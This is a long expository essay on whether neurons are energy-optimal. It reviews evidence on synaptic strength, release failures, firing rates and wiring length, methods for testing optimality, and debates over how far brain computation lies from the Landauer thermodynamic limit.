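If selection has long favoured brains that use less energy, neurons should have energy-saving features, and neuroscientists have proposed many. *Efficient Coding and Energy Efficiency Are Promoted by Balanced Excitatory and Inhibitory Synaptic Currents* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2018) lists ion channels with well-timed opening and closing, synapses that often fail to release transmitter, neurons that fire rarely, short wiring, and a warm body, which reduces the energy each spike uses. In many mammalian neurons, for instance, the sodium channels have mostly shut by the time potassium flows out, so the opposing currents overlap less and the pumps have less sodium to remove.

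A feature can save energy without being the best one available. To show that it is the best, researchers have to compare the real neuron with alternatives.

### How to test whether a design is optimal

To test whether a cell's design is optimal, researchers first choose a quantity that the design supposedly maximises. For energy, this is usually the number of bits of information the cell transmits per molecule of ATP. They hold some features of the cell fixed, such as its shape and the kinds of channel it has, and vary the remaining features, often just one, to find the values that maximise the chosen quantity. They then compare these values with those in real animals. The best values are only a constrained optimum, so they can change if the researchers hold different features fixed.

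In *Optimization principles, revisited*, the physicist William Bialek (2026) argues that a useful optimality claim needs an exact definition of the quantity being optimized and a theory of what limits it. The claim should also predict something that an independent experiment can check. The task has to be hard as well, because if a random design would score almost as well as the best one, a high score in a real animal reveals little about selection.

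For example, many insects have the light-detecting cells of their eyes in a regular grid, while vertebrates have them in a more irregular scatter. When Bialek and his colleagues modelled these arrangements, a grid captured the most information, but a random scatter captured only a few per cent less over a wide range of conditions. A human eye could therefore be near-optimal on this measure even if selection had never affected how these cells are arranged.

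### The strength of a synapse

The receiving side of synapses uses about half of the cortex's signalling energy, so it is a good place to look for savings. A stronger synapse lets in more sodium for each incoming spike, and ion pumps then use energy to remove it. But a stronger synapse also gives the spike more influence over whether the receiving neuron fires, so more information gets through.

*Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* (Harris, Engl et al., 2019) studied the synapses through which the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, sends visual signals to the cortex. Each receiving cell has hundreds of these synapses and many more from other cortical cells, so a single thalamic axon has little influence. The researchers built a detailed computer model of a receiving cell, gave it continuous background input, and added one more thalamic axon with three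 synapses on the cell.

They measured information by how much the axon's spikes improved a prediction of the cell's own spikes based on the cell's recent activity. They calculated energy use as the ATP needed to pump out the sodium that entered.

They then multiplied the strength of all the synapses from the thalamus by factors ranging from 0 to 9.6, leaving the cortical inputs unchanged. At normal strength, the axon transmitted about half a bit per second. Making the synapses 20% stronger raised this by about 16%, so their normal strength does not maximise information. But energy use rose roughly in proportion to strength, and information per ATP was highest at normal strength. This was still true when the energy for the cell's output spikes was included.

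The same figures show that efficiency falls slowly near its peak. A synapse that uses 20% more energy to transmit 16% more information is only about 3% less efficient.

Harris and colleagues also tested real cells in slices of rat brain. They stimulated an axon from the thalamus and recorded the current it produced in a cortical cell. Then they used an electronic device to inject current into the cell, imitating synapses of several strengths, from weaker than normal to three times normal. Averaged across six cells, efficiency was again highest close to normal strength. The nearest strengths they tested were 0.75 and 1.5 times normal, and they do not claim to have found the exact peak.

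In the slices, unlike in the model, the total amount of information also peaked near normal strength. This part of the experiment therefore can't show whether the synapse maximises information per ATP or simply information. Harris and colleagues think the difference arose from having to inject all the current at the cell body. The evidence that these synapses give up information to save energy comes from the model. The group's earlier experiments on the much stronger synapse between the retina and the thalamus support this idea, since larger currents there would have transmitted more information but less per ATP.

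Both tests also held the cell's conditions fixed. The researchers adjusted the background input so that the cell fired about four times a second, which they take as the average for the cortex. When they removed inhibitory input from the model, the best synaptic strength fell to 0.8 times normal. The study therefore supports only the claim that these synapses have about the right strength for a cell with this firing rate and these other inputs. A cortex with different firing rates and inputs might do better.

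Under the heading "Design or coincidence?", Harris and colleagues ask whether selection for energy efficiency produced the match. Selection for something else could have led to the same strength. They suggest comparing related species to see whether synapses became more efficient as they evolved.

They also point out a conflict with memory. Brains store what they learn partly by changing the strength of synapses, which would be impossible if every synapse stayed at its most efficient strength. Their best explanation is that synapses are efficient on average. They expect strengths to vary more in brain regions that learn a lot and in young animals.

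### Synapses that often fail

At many synapses in the cortex, a spike often arrives without releasing any transmitter. Harris and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a low chance of release can maximise information per unit of energy, even though the sending neuron has already used energy on the spike.

Failures to release transmitter save energy when an axon has several contacts on the same neuron. Suppose it has three, as in the model above, and the receiving neuron can detect a single packet of transmitter. If every contact releases a packet for every spike, two of the three packets are redundant. If each contact instead releases a packet with a probability of one quarter, at least one packet still arrives for 58% of spikes, while the average number of packets per spike falls from 3 to 0.75. An axon that fires four times a second then transmits about half as much information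 with a quarter of the transmission energy.

With only one contact, the same failure rate would leave about a fifth of the information for a quarter of the energy, which is slightly less efficient than having no failures. So whether failures are efficient depends on the number of contacts. A single contact that never failed would be more efficient than the three unreliable ones. It would transmit all the information with one packet per spike, which is twice as much information for a third more energy. Low release probability may therefore be best when there are several contacts, which could exist for some other reason, such as learning or protection against damage.

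William Levy and Robert Baxter offered another explanation for synaptic failures in 2002. A cortical neuron has thousands of inputs but one output, which can pass on only a small part of the information that arrives. Occasional failures at the inputs therefore lose very little information that would have been passed on. A low release probability also lets a synapse strengthen its response when several spikes arrive in quick succession, a benefit unrelated to energy.

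### How often a neuron should fire

Levy and Baxter also produced the classic argument for sparse firing, in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes* (1996). They divided time into short steps, in each of which a neuron either fires or stays silent. If it fires with probability p, each step can carry at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of one bit when p is a half, because the spikes are then hardest to predict. A neuron that never fires carries no information, and neither does one that fires in every step.

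Energy changes the answer. Let a silent step use one unit of energy and a step with a spike use r units, including the energy that the spike goes on to use at synapses. The average energy per step is then 1 + (r − 1)p. To find the most efficient firing rate, one divides H(p) by this average and looks for the value of p that makes the result largest. Calculus gives a neat condition:

p = (1 − p)^r

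If a spike used no more energy than silence, r would be 1 and the best p would still be a half. As spikes use more energy relative to silence, the best p falls.

The energy budget for the cortex, described earlier, gives a rough value for r. With time steps of 2 milliseconds, a neuron would convey the most information at 250 spikes per second, ignoring energy. At the average cortical rate of four per second, p is 0.008. Holding the resting potential takes 20% of signalling energy, and the other 80% depends on spikes. Spikes therefore account for four times as much energy as resting does, though they occur in only 0.8% of steps, so r is about 500. The best firing rate is then just under five per second, close to the actual four.

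This agreement is partly luck, because the calculation left out the quarter of the cortex's energy that goes to housekeeping whether or not its neurons fire. Including it lowers r to about 190 and doubles the best rate to about ten per second. The peak in efficiency is also broad, so with r at 190, a neuron firing four times a second is still about 90% as efficient as one firing at the best rate.

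Levy and Baxter's argument explains well why cortical neurons fire a few times a second on average rather than hundreds of times. It can't establish that four spikes a second is better than ten, and it leaves out noise and patterns that extend over several time steps. Sterling and Laughlin give another reason for low rates. Faster firing needs a thicker axon, and an axon's energy use rises with the square of its diameter.

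### The length of the wiring

Axons take up space and use energy along their whole length, so a brain could save both by placing connected neurons close together. The best animal for testing this is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons whose connections researchers have mapped. Most of its neurons sit in clusters called ganglia.

In 1994, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak calculated how much wiring the worm C. elegans would need for every possible order of its 11 ganglia along its body. Of the nearly 40 million orders, the real one needed the least wiring.

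Beth Chen, David Hall and Dmitri Chklovskii ran a more detailed test in 2006. They kept the worm's connections, sense organs and muscles fixed and calculated where 279 individual neurons should go to minimise the wiring. Most of the real neurons were close to their predicted positions, but some were far away. They suggested that the exceptions were related to how axons find their way as they grow and to the special role of neurons that control movement, and they modified their measure of wiring cost to reflect this.

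Also in 2006, Marcus Kaiser and Claus Hilgetag reached a less favourable result. They searched by computer for rearrangements that would save wiring, and found that moving the worm's neurons could shorten its total wiring by 48%, while rearranging 95 areas of the macaque cortex could shorten the connections between them by 32%.

These results are compatible. Cherniak rearranged whole ganglia, and even the best order of ganglia can leave many neurons in the wrong ganglion. Kaiser and Hilgetag's search could move those neurons out. Chen and colleagues reported how far neurons were from their ideal positions, and a layout can look close to ideal by that measure even if a few badly placed neurons with long axons add a lot of wiring.

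Kaiser and Hilgetag also found a likely reason for the extra length. Real nervous systems include some long-distance connections. When the researchers replaced these networks with ones that had only the shortest possible connections, signals had to pass through more neurons to get from one part to another. The longer wiring may therefore be worth the energy it uses because it lets signals arrive in fewer steps.

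Saving energy may not be the main reason for short wiring, because short axons also save space and deliver signals sooner. For example, Harris and colleagues list the separation of the brain into grey and white matter as an energy-saving feature, but the study they cite for it is about reducing delays.

### Choosing the objective after seeing the data

When wiring length failed to predict the positions of some neurons, some researchers changed what they were minimising. Others looked for a part of the network that was optimally wired even though the whole was not, as *Optimally wired subnetwork determines neuroanatomy of Caenorhabditis elegans* describes. Either change may be correct, but researchers with enough freedom to choose the objective and the part of the animal it applies to could make almost any design look optimal.

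The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made this complaint about evolutionary biology in general in 1979. Their main example was St Mark's in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. Mosaics fit beautifully into the tapering triangular spaces between the arches, which they called spandrels. Any dome on such arches will have these spaces, so it would be a mistake to think that the builders made them for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin argued that biologists made the same mistake when they divided an animal into separate traits and invented a purpose for each. If one adaptive story failed, biologists tried another, and they rarely considered that a trait might be a by-product of how the body grows.

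Bialek treats this as a caution, not as an objection to all claims about optimality. A story about purpose differs from a calculation that can turn out wrong. He also thinks the spandrel example weakens the argument it was meant to support. Many shapes would display a mosaic well, but few can hold up a dome, so the spandrels look like a good solution to the harder problem.

His answer works best when a calculation gives a precise prediction before anyone sees the data. Some results in neuroscience come close to this, such as Levy and Baxter's formula, which has only one unknown, r. Even then, a good match may not show what selection favored. Yu and colleagues simulated a network of 250 neurons and varied the balance between excitatory and inhibitory connections. Information and information per unit of energy both peaked at the same intermediate balance. Finding that balance in a real cortex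 would therefore fit selection for saving energy and selection for better signals equally well.

### What selection rewards

Choosing the right objective is hard partly because selection favors information per ATP only as far as it helps survival and reproduction, which also depend on speed, robustness and growth.

The theoretical neuroscientist Romain Brette, in *What is computational neuroscience*, doubts that evolution optimises any fixed quantity. Bees' colour vision suits the flowers they visit, but flowers have also evolved colours that suit bees, so the best colour vision for a bee changed as both evolved. Saying that evolution always maximises reproduction can't explain why a brain has one design instead of another, because this is true of every species, including those without brains.

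Brette accepts that energy plays a role. He argues that populations grow until food is scarce, so mutations that help organisms use food more efficiently tend to spread. But the result is only a local optimum. His view therefore supports step 5 of the energy argument, that brains are efficient by now, but not step 6, that they are near a physical limit.

The squid's giant axon shows how much the choice of objective matters. It triggers the squid's escape from predators, so its signals have to be fast. In 1975, the physiologist Alan Hodgkin calculated the density of sodium channels that would make the signal fastest. More channels produce a stronger current, but they also increase the charge needed to change the membrane's voltage. His prediction was of the right order of magnitude. Here too, a wide range of densities would have given nearly the same speed.

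The same axon uses energy inefficiently. In the classic model, each spike uses three to four times the energy it needs, although later measurements gave a lower figure. The usual explanation is that the waste hardly matters because the axon rarely fires. Hodgkin estimated that it fires at most a few times a minute, so its spikes let in only about 1/300 as much sodium as leaks in anyway.

Brette finds this explanation weak, because a gene that affects spikes in one axon probably affects them in others too. He suggests that more efficient spikes would need additional proteins, which the cell would have to maintain all the time. In an axon that almost never fires, maintaining these proteins could use more energy than they saved. This is plausible and testable, but it makes an axon that looked wasteful look efficient again by counting another use of energy, and Gould and Lewontin worried about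 this kind of reasoning.

Information per ATP is a good objective only under particular conditions. If a brain needs a certain amount of information and can spread it over any number of neurons, it uses the least energy when each neuron works at its most efficient rate. In Levy and Baxter's model with r at 190, seven neurons firing ten times a second can carry as much information as one firing 250 times a second, using about a third of the energy. But the animal has to grow all seven, fit them into its head and connect them. If space or growth limits the animal more than energy does, faster firing could be better.

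Bits also differ in value. Information about an approaching predator may save an animal's life, while the same number of bits about the texture of a leaf may be useless. *Bayesian efficient coding* describes one way to allow for this, by replacing information with a more general measure of how much the animal loses from its remaining uncertainty. But nobody knows how much energy a given improvement in survival is worth. Bialek notes that even where researchers can estimate a visual cell's energy use, they have no way to compare it with the benefit of seeing better.

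A signal also has to be useful to the neurons that receive it. In *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, Koren and Panzeri (2026) note that correlated firing among neurons in the cortex usually reduces the information they carry as a group. A group that maximised information would therefore avoid it. Yet in several experiments, firing was more correlated when mice made correct choices than when they made mistakes.

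Koren and Panzeri argue that a receiving neuron adds up its inputs over a very short time, so spikes that arrive together are more likely to make it fire. In their models, the next neuron receives the most information when the spikes are moderately correlated, even though correlation reduces the information carried by the sending group. Someone who counted bits only in the sending group would wrongly conclude that it was badly designed.

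### Measuring how optimal a design is

Researchers have developed ways to make optimality tests less dependent on judgement. Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, treat optimality as a statistical hypothesis. They start with the whole range of designs that a cell could physically have and give each one a score, U, for how well it meets the objective. If nothing has favoured high scores, the real cell should look like a random draw from this range. If something has, designs with high scores should be more common. They describe this by making the probability of each design proportional to

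e^(βU)

where β measures how strongly the cells favour high scores. When β is zero, every design is equally likely, and when it is very large, almost all cells have the best design. The researchers estimate β from recordings and check whether it is significantly above zero.

They demonstrated the method on simulated neurons whose two adjustable features were the level of input at which they tend to fire and how sharply their response rises around that level. With only 20 observations from each of three neurons, the test found significant evidence of optimisation in the highest-scoring one but not in the other two. In another simulation, the method correctly found almost no sign of optimisation in a population of neurons with very similar designs that all scored poorly, so it doesn't treat similarity alone as evidence of optimisation.

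A significant result can still reflect a small effect, so Młynarski and colleagues also place each population on a scale from 0, the average score of a random design, to 1, the best possible score. This is more informative than calling a neuron optimal or not, and it allows for the likelihood that evolution moved a design towards the optimum without reaching it.

The score depends on which designs the researchers consider possible. Including many useless ones lowers the random average, so the real neuron looks better by comparison. The real neuron also looks closer to the best if they leave out some excellent designs, perhaps because no known cell has them. Nor can researchers tell from a high score why the design evolved, since selection for speed might produce a design that also happens to save energy.

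The same approach can help with the choice of objective. Młynarski and colleagues use an objective that rewards neurons for information and penalizes them for firing, then estimate the size of the penalty from the data. The objective is still fitted to the data, but researchers can check it by estimating the penalty from some recordings and using it to predict others. *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* proposes a similar check, using an objective inferred under one set of conditions to predict how the network responds under another. The method assumes the optimality that the energy argument is meant to establish, and the paper warns that the inferred objective could be misleading if the network is only approximately optimal.

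Koren and Panzeri simulated networks that had to track a changing signal, optimising some for accuracy alone and others for accuracy with a penalty on spikes. For both objectives, they adjusted four properties, including the amount of noise and the relative strength of some of the inhibitory connections. Both kinds of network tracked the signal about equally well, but in different ways.

When the researchers repeated the same signal to the best network optimised for accuracy alone, the variance in the number of spikes was about half the mean. In the sensory cortex the two are roughly equal, as they were in the best network with the penalty. The penalty also led to stronger inhibition, another common feature of the cortex.

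This is better evidence than a feature that merely looks economical, because the researchers did not optimise the networks to match the cortex's variability. *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* argues that when optimising a model for a task produces a feature found in real brains, there is good reason to think the feature contributes to the task. But the networks were penalised for spikes, not for measured ATP use, and other disadvantages of frequent firing might have had the same effect. The result makes it more likely that the cortex limits its activity for a reason, and saving energy is an obvious candidate.

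A Pareto analysis lets researchers avoid choosing a single objective. They calculate the frontier for objectives such as accuracy, speed and energy use, and check whether real neurons are on it. They don't need to know how much ATP a gain in speed justifies. The squid's axon, for example, might be on the frontier because of its speed, despite the energy it uses.

Adding measures makes the test easier to pass, because an alternative must then match a real neuron on more of them to beat it. With enough measures, nearly every design is on the frontier. The alternatives also come from the researchers' model, which usually includes only cells with familiar membranes, channels and synapses, not every device that physics allows.

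## How far neural signalling is from the thermodynamic minimum

Researchers measure how far neurons are from the thermodynamic minimum by estimating the energy a neuron uses per bit of information it handles and comparing it with the Landauer limit, kT ln 2. The energy is easier to estimate, and most of the disagreement is about which bits to count.

### Measurements from the fly's eye

Some of the best figures come from the blowfly's retina, where light-sensing cells use graded signals, voltages that vary smoothly with brightness, rather than spikes. In 1998, Simon Laughlin, Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and John Anderson used measurements from this retina to estimate the ATP needed for each bit, much as Niven and colleagues later did for four species of fly. A chemical synapse needed about 10,000 ATP molecules per bit. Spikes needed 1 million to 10 million, as did graded signals in a light-sensing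 cell or in a neuron further along the pathway.

At 20 to 25 kT per ATP molecule, these figures convert as follows:

| Signal | ATP per bit | Energy per bit | Multiple of kT ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical synapse | 10⁴ | 2 to 2.5 × 10⁵ kT | About 300,000 |
| Graded signal or spike | 10⁶ to 10⁷ | 2 × 10⁷ to 2.5 × 10⁸ kT | 30 million to 360 million |

The cells that Niven and colleagues measured fall in the same range. A blowfly cell uses 7 × 10⁹ ATP molecules a second to transmit 1,000 bits, or 7 million per bit, and their fruit fly figures work out at about 1.4 million per bit.

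Part of the gap comes from sending clear signals through noise. Levy and colleagues use a formula of Claude Shannon's, the founder of information theory, to reach kT ln 2 without mentioning erasure. If a channel has bandwidth B (the range of frequencies it can carry) and signal power P, and its only noise is thermal, it can transmit at most

C = B log₂(1 + P/(B × kT))

bits per second. The energy per bit is P/C, and it approaches kT ln 2 as the signal becomes very weak compared with the noise. A stronger signal carries more information but uses more energy for each bit. If S is the ratio of signal to noise, the energy per bit is S/ln(1 + S) times the minimum. This explains why Laughlin's group concluded that several weak pathways can transmit information more economically than one strong pathway.

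But the need for clear signals explains only a small part of the excess. A signal 1,000 times as powerful as thermal noise would need about 145 times the minimum energy per bit, while the measured figures are hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions of times the minimum. Neurons also face other kinds of noise, such as that from synapses failing at random. Karbowski (2024), in *Information Thermodynamics*, notes that thermal noise is not the most important kind at the level of the whole neuron.

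These ratios are fairly trustworthy because the researchers measured the information. But the ratios apply to a fly's visual system, and to sending information more than to computing with it.

### The energy needed to charge one neuron

The calculation that Levy and colleagues called a "glaring failure" for the energy-efficiency hypothesis is about computing, and models a cortical neuron as a device that adds up its inputs until it reaches threshold, fires, and resets.

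A cell membrane stores charge, so changing its voltage involves energy, just as it does in a capacitor. Levy and colleagues use a capacitance of 300 picofarads, or 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads. The energy in a capacitor is half the capacitance times the square of the voltage. Moving the neuron from rest at −66 millivolts to threshold at −50 therefore involves

½ × 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × (0.066² − 0.050²) ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules.

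On the paper's assumption that the timing of each spike conveys 6 bits, signalling uses about 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit, or about 16 million times kT ln 2 (the paper gives 17 million). If a spike conveyed only one bit, the ratio would be nearly 100 million.

The energy figure is also far too low for a working cortex, because it leaves out inhibition and leaks. By their estimate, 25 typical inputs would be enough to make a resting neuron fire if nothing opposed them. But a cortical neuron has about 5,000 active inputs between one spike and the next, and even if half fail, 2,500 get through. Most of these only offset inhibition and leaks, so the neuron uses about 100 times as much energy, or more than a billion times the thermodynamic minimum. This figure still excludes the spike itself, the release of transmitter and the cell's upkeep.

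A cruder calculation gives a similar answer. The human cortex uses about half of the brain's 20 watts, and *Brain Efficiency* puts its neuron count at about 20 billion. If each neuron fires four times a second and each spike conveys 6 bits, the cortex uses 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per bit, about 7 billion times the thermodynamic minimum. This calculation counts all the energy the cortex uses.

Levy and colleagues attribute part of the high figure to the way a neuron gets its information, which is by adding up many inputs. Each additional bit requires four times as many inputs, so 6 bits require about 4,000. They estimate that this alone keeps the computation's energy use at least 100 times above kT.

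### Whether a narrower definition of computation closes the gap

Levy and colleagues respond mainly by separating computation from communication. The sodium channels near the start of the axon have charged parts that shift when the voltage changes, and this shift opens the pore. They propose that the neuron computes only when these charges move. They classify everything that delivers the voltage change to the channels as communication, including charging the large membrane that covers the neuron's branches.

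With about 750 of these channels, the moving charges account for only 0.002% of the energy, and the other 99.998% is communication. That 0.002% is still 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per bit, about 900 times the limit. Levy and colleagues therefore narrow their definition of computation again, to the last charge movement before the neuron reaches threshold. This movement takes 2.6 elementary charges across 50 millivolts and uses 2.1 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, or about 7 kT ln 2, although the paper gives 5.6. If it produces all 6 bits, the neuron computes at close to kT ln 2 per bit.

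To explain how one movement could produce 6 bits, they suggest that channels near the start of the axon amplify and sharpen the last few inputs. The exact time of the spike would then depend mainly on the about five inputs that arrive in the final eighth of a millisecond. They offer no measurement that tests this conjecture.

The argument assumes much of what it needs to establish. Levy and colleagues say that they were looking for a process that uses kT ln 2 per bit, and that they interpret neurons "through the assumption of energy-efficient computation". The last step can determine the time of the spike only because thousands of earlier inputs brought the voltage close to threshold. Counting all of the information but only the energy of the last step therefore understates the energy used per bit.

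They also compare the size of an input with thermal noise. Thermal motion makes the membrane's voltage fluctuate by about √(kT/C), or 3.8 microvolts, where C here is the capacitance. Dividing the 16 millivolts to threshold among 5,000 inputs gives a similar figure, 3.2 microvolts each, but this is the average effect left after inhibition and leaks have cancelled most of what the inputs do. If 25 unopposed inputs can make the neuron fire, each moves the voltage by about 0.6 millivolts, more than 150 times the thermal noise.

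Levy and colleagues themselves ask why selection would refine a process that uses only 0.002% of the energy spent on the receiving side of synapses. The energy budget described earlier suggests that the receiving side uses about 19% of the human brain's energy. Eliminating that 0.002% would therefore save about 0.0004% of the brain's energy, less than a sixtieth of the smallest saving that selection can act on in humans. Levy and colleagues answer that the first neurons, some 600 million years ago, may have had short branches and only a few synapses, so the channels would have used a much larger share of the energy. Selection would have refined the channels then, and later neurons would have inherited them.

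This is a reasonable account of how one molecular switch could have become very efficient. It doesn't extend to the rest of the neuron, which uses nearly all the energy, and an animal has to find food for the whole neuron.

Levy's later work supports the lower estimate of the brain's efficiency. In 2021, he and Victoria Calvert estimated that the human cortex uses about 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication. Even for computation alone, they found that neurons were about 100 million times less efficient than the theoretical best.

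### Cannell's higher minimum: the reliable bit

Levy and colleagues narrowed the gap by counting less of the neuron's energy. Cannell instead argues that the minimum is much higher than kT ln 2. He later used this argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI who had put the brain's energy use at about a million times the limit.

A device can approach kT ln 2 only by erasing a bit extremely slowly or, Cannell argues, by accepting a result that is as likely to be wrong as right. The chance that thermal noise flips a bit by pushing it over a barrier of energy E falls roughly as e^(−E/kT). According to *Brain Efficiency*, a bit with 0.1 electronvolts, or about 4 kT, is wrong about 1% of the time. At 1 electronvolt, about 37 kT, errors are extremely rare. Cannell takes the range from 0.1 to 1 electronvolt as the minimum energy for a bit.

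In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil objects that the energy holding a bit in place need not turn into heat. A device can in principle recover most of it during erasure, as a compressed spring can return its energy by pushing against something while it expands. Only kT ln 2 has to become heat, however reliable the bit was. Cannell cites a paper by Michael Frank for the higher figure. Frank assumes in one section that all the energy is lost, then explains in the next how a device could recover some of it.

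Cannell answered that ordinary chips and brains do lose all of the energy. He also argued that erasure can go wrong, and that correcting the errors requires more erasures. DaemonicSigil accepted the figure of 1 electronvolt for devices that can't recover the energy, so the two still disagreed only about hypothetical machines, by a factor of up to 100.

Even if Cannell is completely right about reliability, most of the gap remains. Levy and colleagues' simple neuron uses about 290,000 electronvolts per bit before inhibition. To bring the brain within a factor of ten of a limit, Cannell has to count the movement of signals through every nanometre of wiring and a precise multiplication at every synapse, which is much more work than the bits in its spikes.

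### The energy needed to move a bit

Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about 1 nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron with 1 electronvolt of energy. Each tile uses at least the energy of one bit to pass on a signal. The minimum is therefore 0.1 to 1 electronvolt per nanometre, or roughly 10 to 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre. This is close to what wires on real chips use.

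The model gives a minimum power of 0.1 to 1 watts for all the brain's axons and dendrites, carrying an average of 10 bits a second. Cannell reports that estimates of this wiring's actual power use are within about a factor of ten of that minimum.

DaemonicSigil objects that thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. Commenters on *Brain Efficiency* also doubted that the model describes ordinary wires. One called it "non-physical" because wires lose energy through radiation, resistance and repeated charging, none of which should produce a fixed loss per nanometre.

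Another reader gave a counterexample to Cannell's model. A 10-gigabit Ethernet connection can send data along 100 metres of copper cable using 2 to 5 watts at each end, which is 2 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, counting traffic in both directions. At the cable's voltage of about 2.5 volts, the minimum under Cannell's model would be well over 100 femtojoules. Ethernet is ordinary irreversible technology, so the example counts against the model even as a limit for conventional machines. The cable is far thicker than an axon or a wire on a chip, and thin wires may well need more energy, but a minimum that depends on the wire's thickness is not a thermodynamic limit.

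In his defence, Cannell pointed out that his model's prediction matches an idealised calculation of capacitance. The model predicts that a wire stores one electron per volt for every 1.23 nanometres of length, or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre. The idealised calculation assumes that the wires on a chip have half the capacitance of an ideal coaxial cable, and it produces about the same figure. He thought the chance of a coincidence was close to zero.

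The match helps to explain why his model works for chips, which charge their wires to about 1 volt. But the result isn't a minimum, because the energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to the square of the voltage. At 100 millivolts, about the height of a spike, a wire with this capacitance would need only 0.65 femtojoules per millimetre, a fifteenth of Cannell's lowest figure. Each millimetre would still hold about 150,000 kT, so thermal noise would hardly disturb the signal.

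Light could save energy over longer distances. In the discussion below DaemonicSigil's essay, one participant cited a Berkeley group's analysis of how optical links on a chip might use 1 femtojoule per bit from end to end. By Cannell's figures, such a link would use less energy than any wire longer than 6 to 60 micrometres. Cannell replied that replacing every connection longer than about 100 micrometres might affect half of the wiring and save perhaps a factor of two. He considers optical parts too bulky for the remaining short connections, which may be true but is a claim about engineering.

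### The energy needed for a multiplication

Cannell treats each event at a synapse as an analog multiplication, in which the number of charged particles that cross the membrane represents the size of the signal. If the particles cross independently and at random, a signal of N particles varies by about √N. Distinguishing 256 levels, which is 8-bit precision, requires √N to be about 256, so N must be about 65,000. Cannell estimates that roughly 100,000 particles are needed.

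At somewhat less than 0.1 electronvolts per carrier, a multiplication needs about 6,000 electronvolts. For 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second, the total is 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell notes that the predicted number of carriers matches estimates of how many ions cross the membrane when a synapse transmits.

DaemonicSigil answers that physics doesn't require a multiplication to be analog. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, so even a digital device that erased all of them could in principle use as little as 0.32 electronvolts, nearly 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. If the brain needs some randomness in its signals, the minimum falls further, because taking random bits from warm surroundings is the reverse of erasing them and can supply energy.

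Cannell dismissed the figure of 0.32 electronvolts because it ignores the energy needed for reliable bits and the design of real multipliers. He argues in a discussion of *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* that the fair comparison is between the carriers in an analog multiplier and all the carriers in a digital one, including those in its wiring. This is a good point about chips, since an ordinary 8-bit multiplier contains hundreds of logic gates and, at about 1 electronvolt for each switch and each short piece of wire, could easily need thousands of electronvolts. But the comparison again gives the least energy that a familiar kind of circuit needs, rather than the least that physics allows.

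The assumption of 8-bit precision is a bigger weakness. Each additional bit requires four times as many carriers, so a 5-bit multiplication would need only about 1,000. Cannell cites estimates of around 5 bits for the average synapse in the hippocampus. He argues that the most precise synapses would still account for most of the energy used, because energy rises so steeply with precision.

However, a synapse can store its strength more precisely than it transmits a single spike. Many cortical synapses release no transmitter for most of the spikes that reach them. A synapse that fails three times out of four can have a finely adjusted average strength, but it does not perform an 8-bit multiplication each time a spike arrives. If a single transmission is precise to only one or two bits, Cannell's minimum for synapses falls by a factor of thousands.

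### What "given its size" adds

Cannell estimates that the wiring and synapses together need a minimum of at most about 2 watts. He takes the brain to use 10 watts, so he concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit "given its size".

The condition matters because the wiring minimum is proportional to length. A brain with a tenth of the radius would have wires a tenth as long and needing a tenth of the energy. Cannell accepts this and puts the brain a few orders of magnitude from the limit for a machine of any size, but he argues that heat would prevent much shrinking. He calculates that a tenfold reduction in radius would raise the brain's temperature to about 1,180 kelvin, above the melting point of aluminium, if it used the same power and lost heat only by radiation.

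Several readers pointed out that blood carries heat away from the brain, and air or liquid carries it away from chips, so neither relies on radiation. One reader calculated that water moving at 100 metres a second through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres could remove 400 megawatts as it warmed from 0 to 100°C. A smaller brain with shorter wires would also produce less heat.

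Cannell replied that halving the radius would at best halve the heat from the wiring but would cut the surface area to a quarter. Cooling would therefore limit shrinking at some point, but a formula for radiation can't show where that point is and gives little reason to treat the human brain's present size as a physical requirement.

Cannell also argues indirectly from graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI systems. He estimates that in 2021 they used a few hundred electrons per transistor, which put them at about 100 times his minimum. He thinks the brain performs a similar number of operations per second with about a thirtieth of the energy, and concludes that it must be within a factor of 10 to 100 of the limit. This argument works only if an event at a synapse does about as much computation as an operation on a chip. A reader objected that both brains and AI systems might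 perform orders of magnitude more operations than thinking requires.

### How the count of operations changes the ratio

That objection applies to every estimate for the brain as a whole. The brain's distance from the Landauer limit is

P / (R × b × kT ln 2)

where P is its power, R is the number of operations it performs each second and b is the number of bits that each operation erases. Researchers know P fairly well. They don't know R or b, and the values depend on what they decide to call an operation.

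Under the Landauer limit, a brain that uses 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that such a figure, rounded up to 10²², was a reasonable loose upper bound on the brain's computation, but that the true amount was almost certainly many orders of magnitude lower.

The physicist David Wolpert agrees that the bound greatly overstates what the brain does. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he notes that a neuron uses complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon, and he expects this to be very far from the theoretical limit. Riedel, in discussions with Open Philanthropy, gives the example of the signal that makes a leg kick. The nerve uses far more energy than the limit would require to specify how much to move the muscle. He suspects this is partly because a large system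 with many moving parts needs redundancy.

The table below applies the formula to the same 20-watt brain with 86 billion neurons, using different ways of counting. The first three rows use figures discussed above and treat each synaptic event as a multiplication that erases two 8-bit numbers.

| What counts as an operation | Bits erased per second | Least power at kT ln 2 | 20 watts as a multiple |
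|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes, four per neuron per second, 6 bits each | 2 × 10¹² | 6 × 10⁻⁹ watts | 3 billion |
| 10¹⁴ synaptic events, 16 bits each | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ watts | 4 million |
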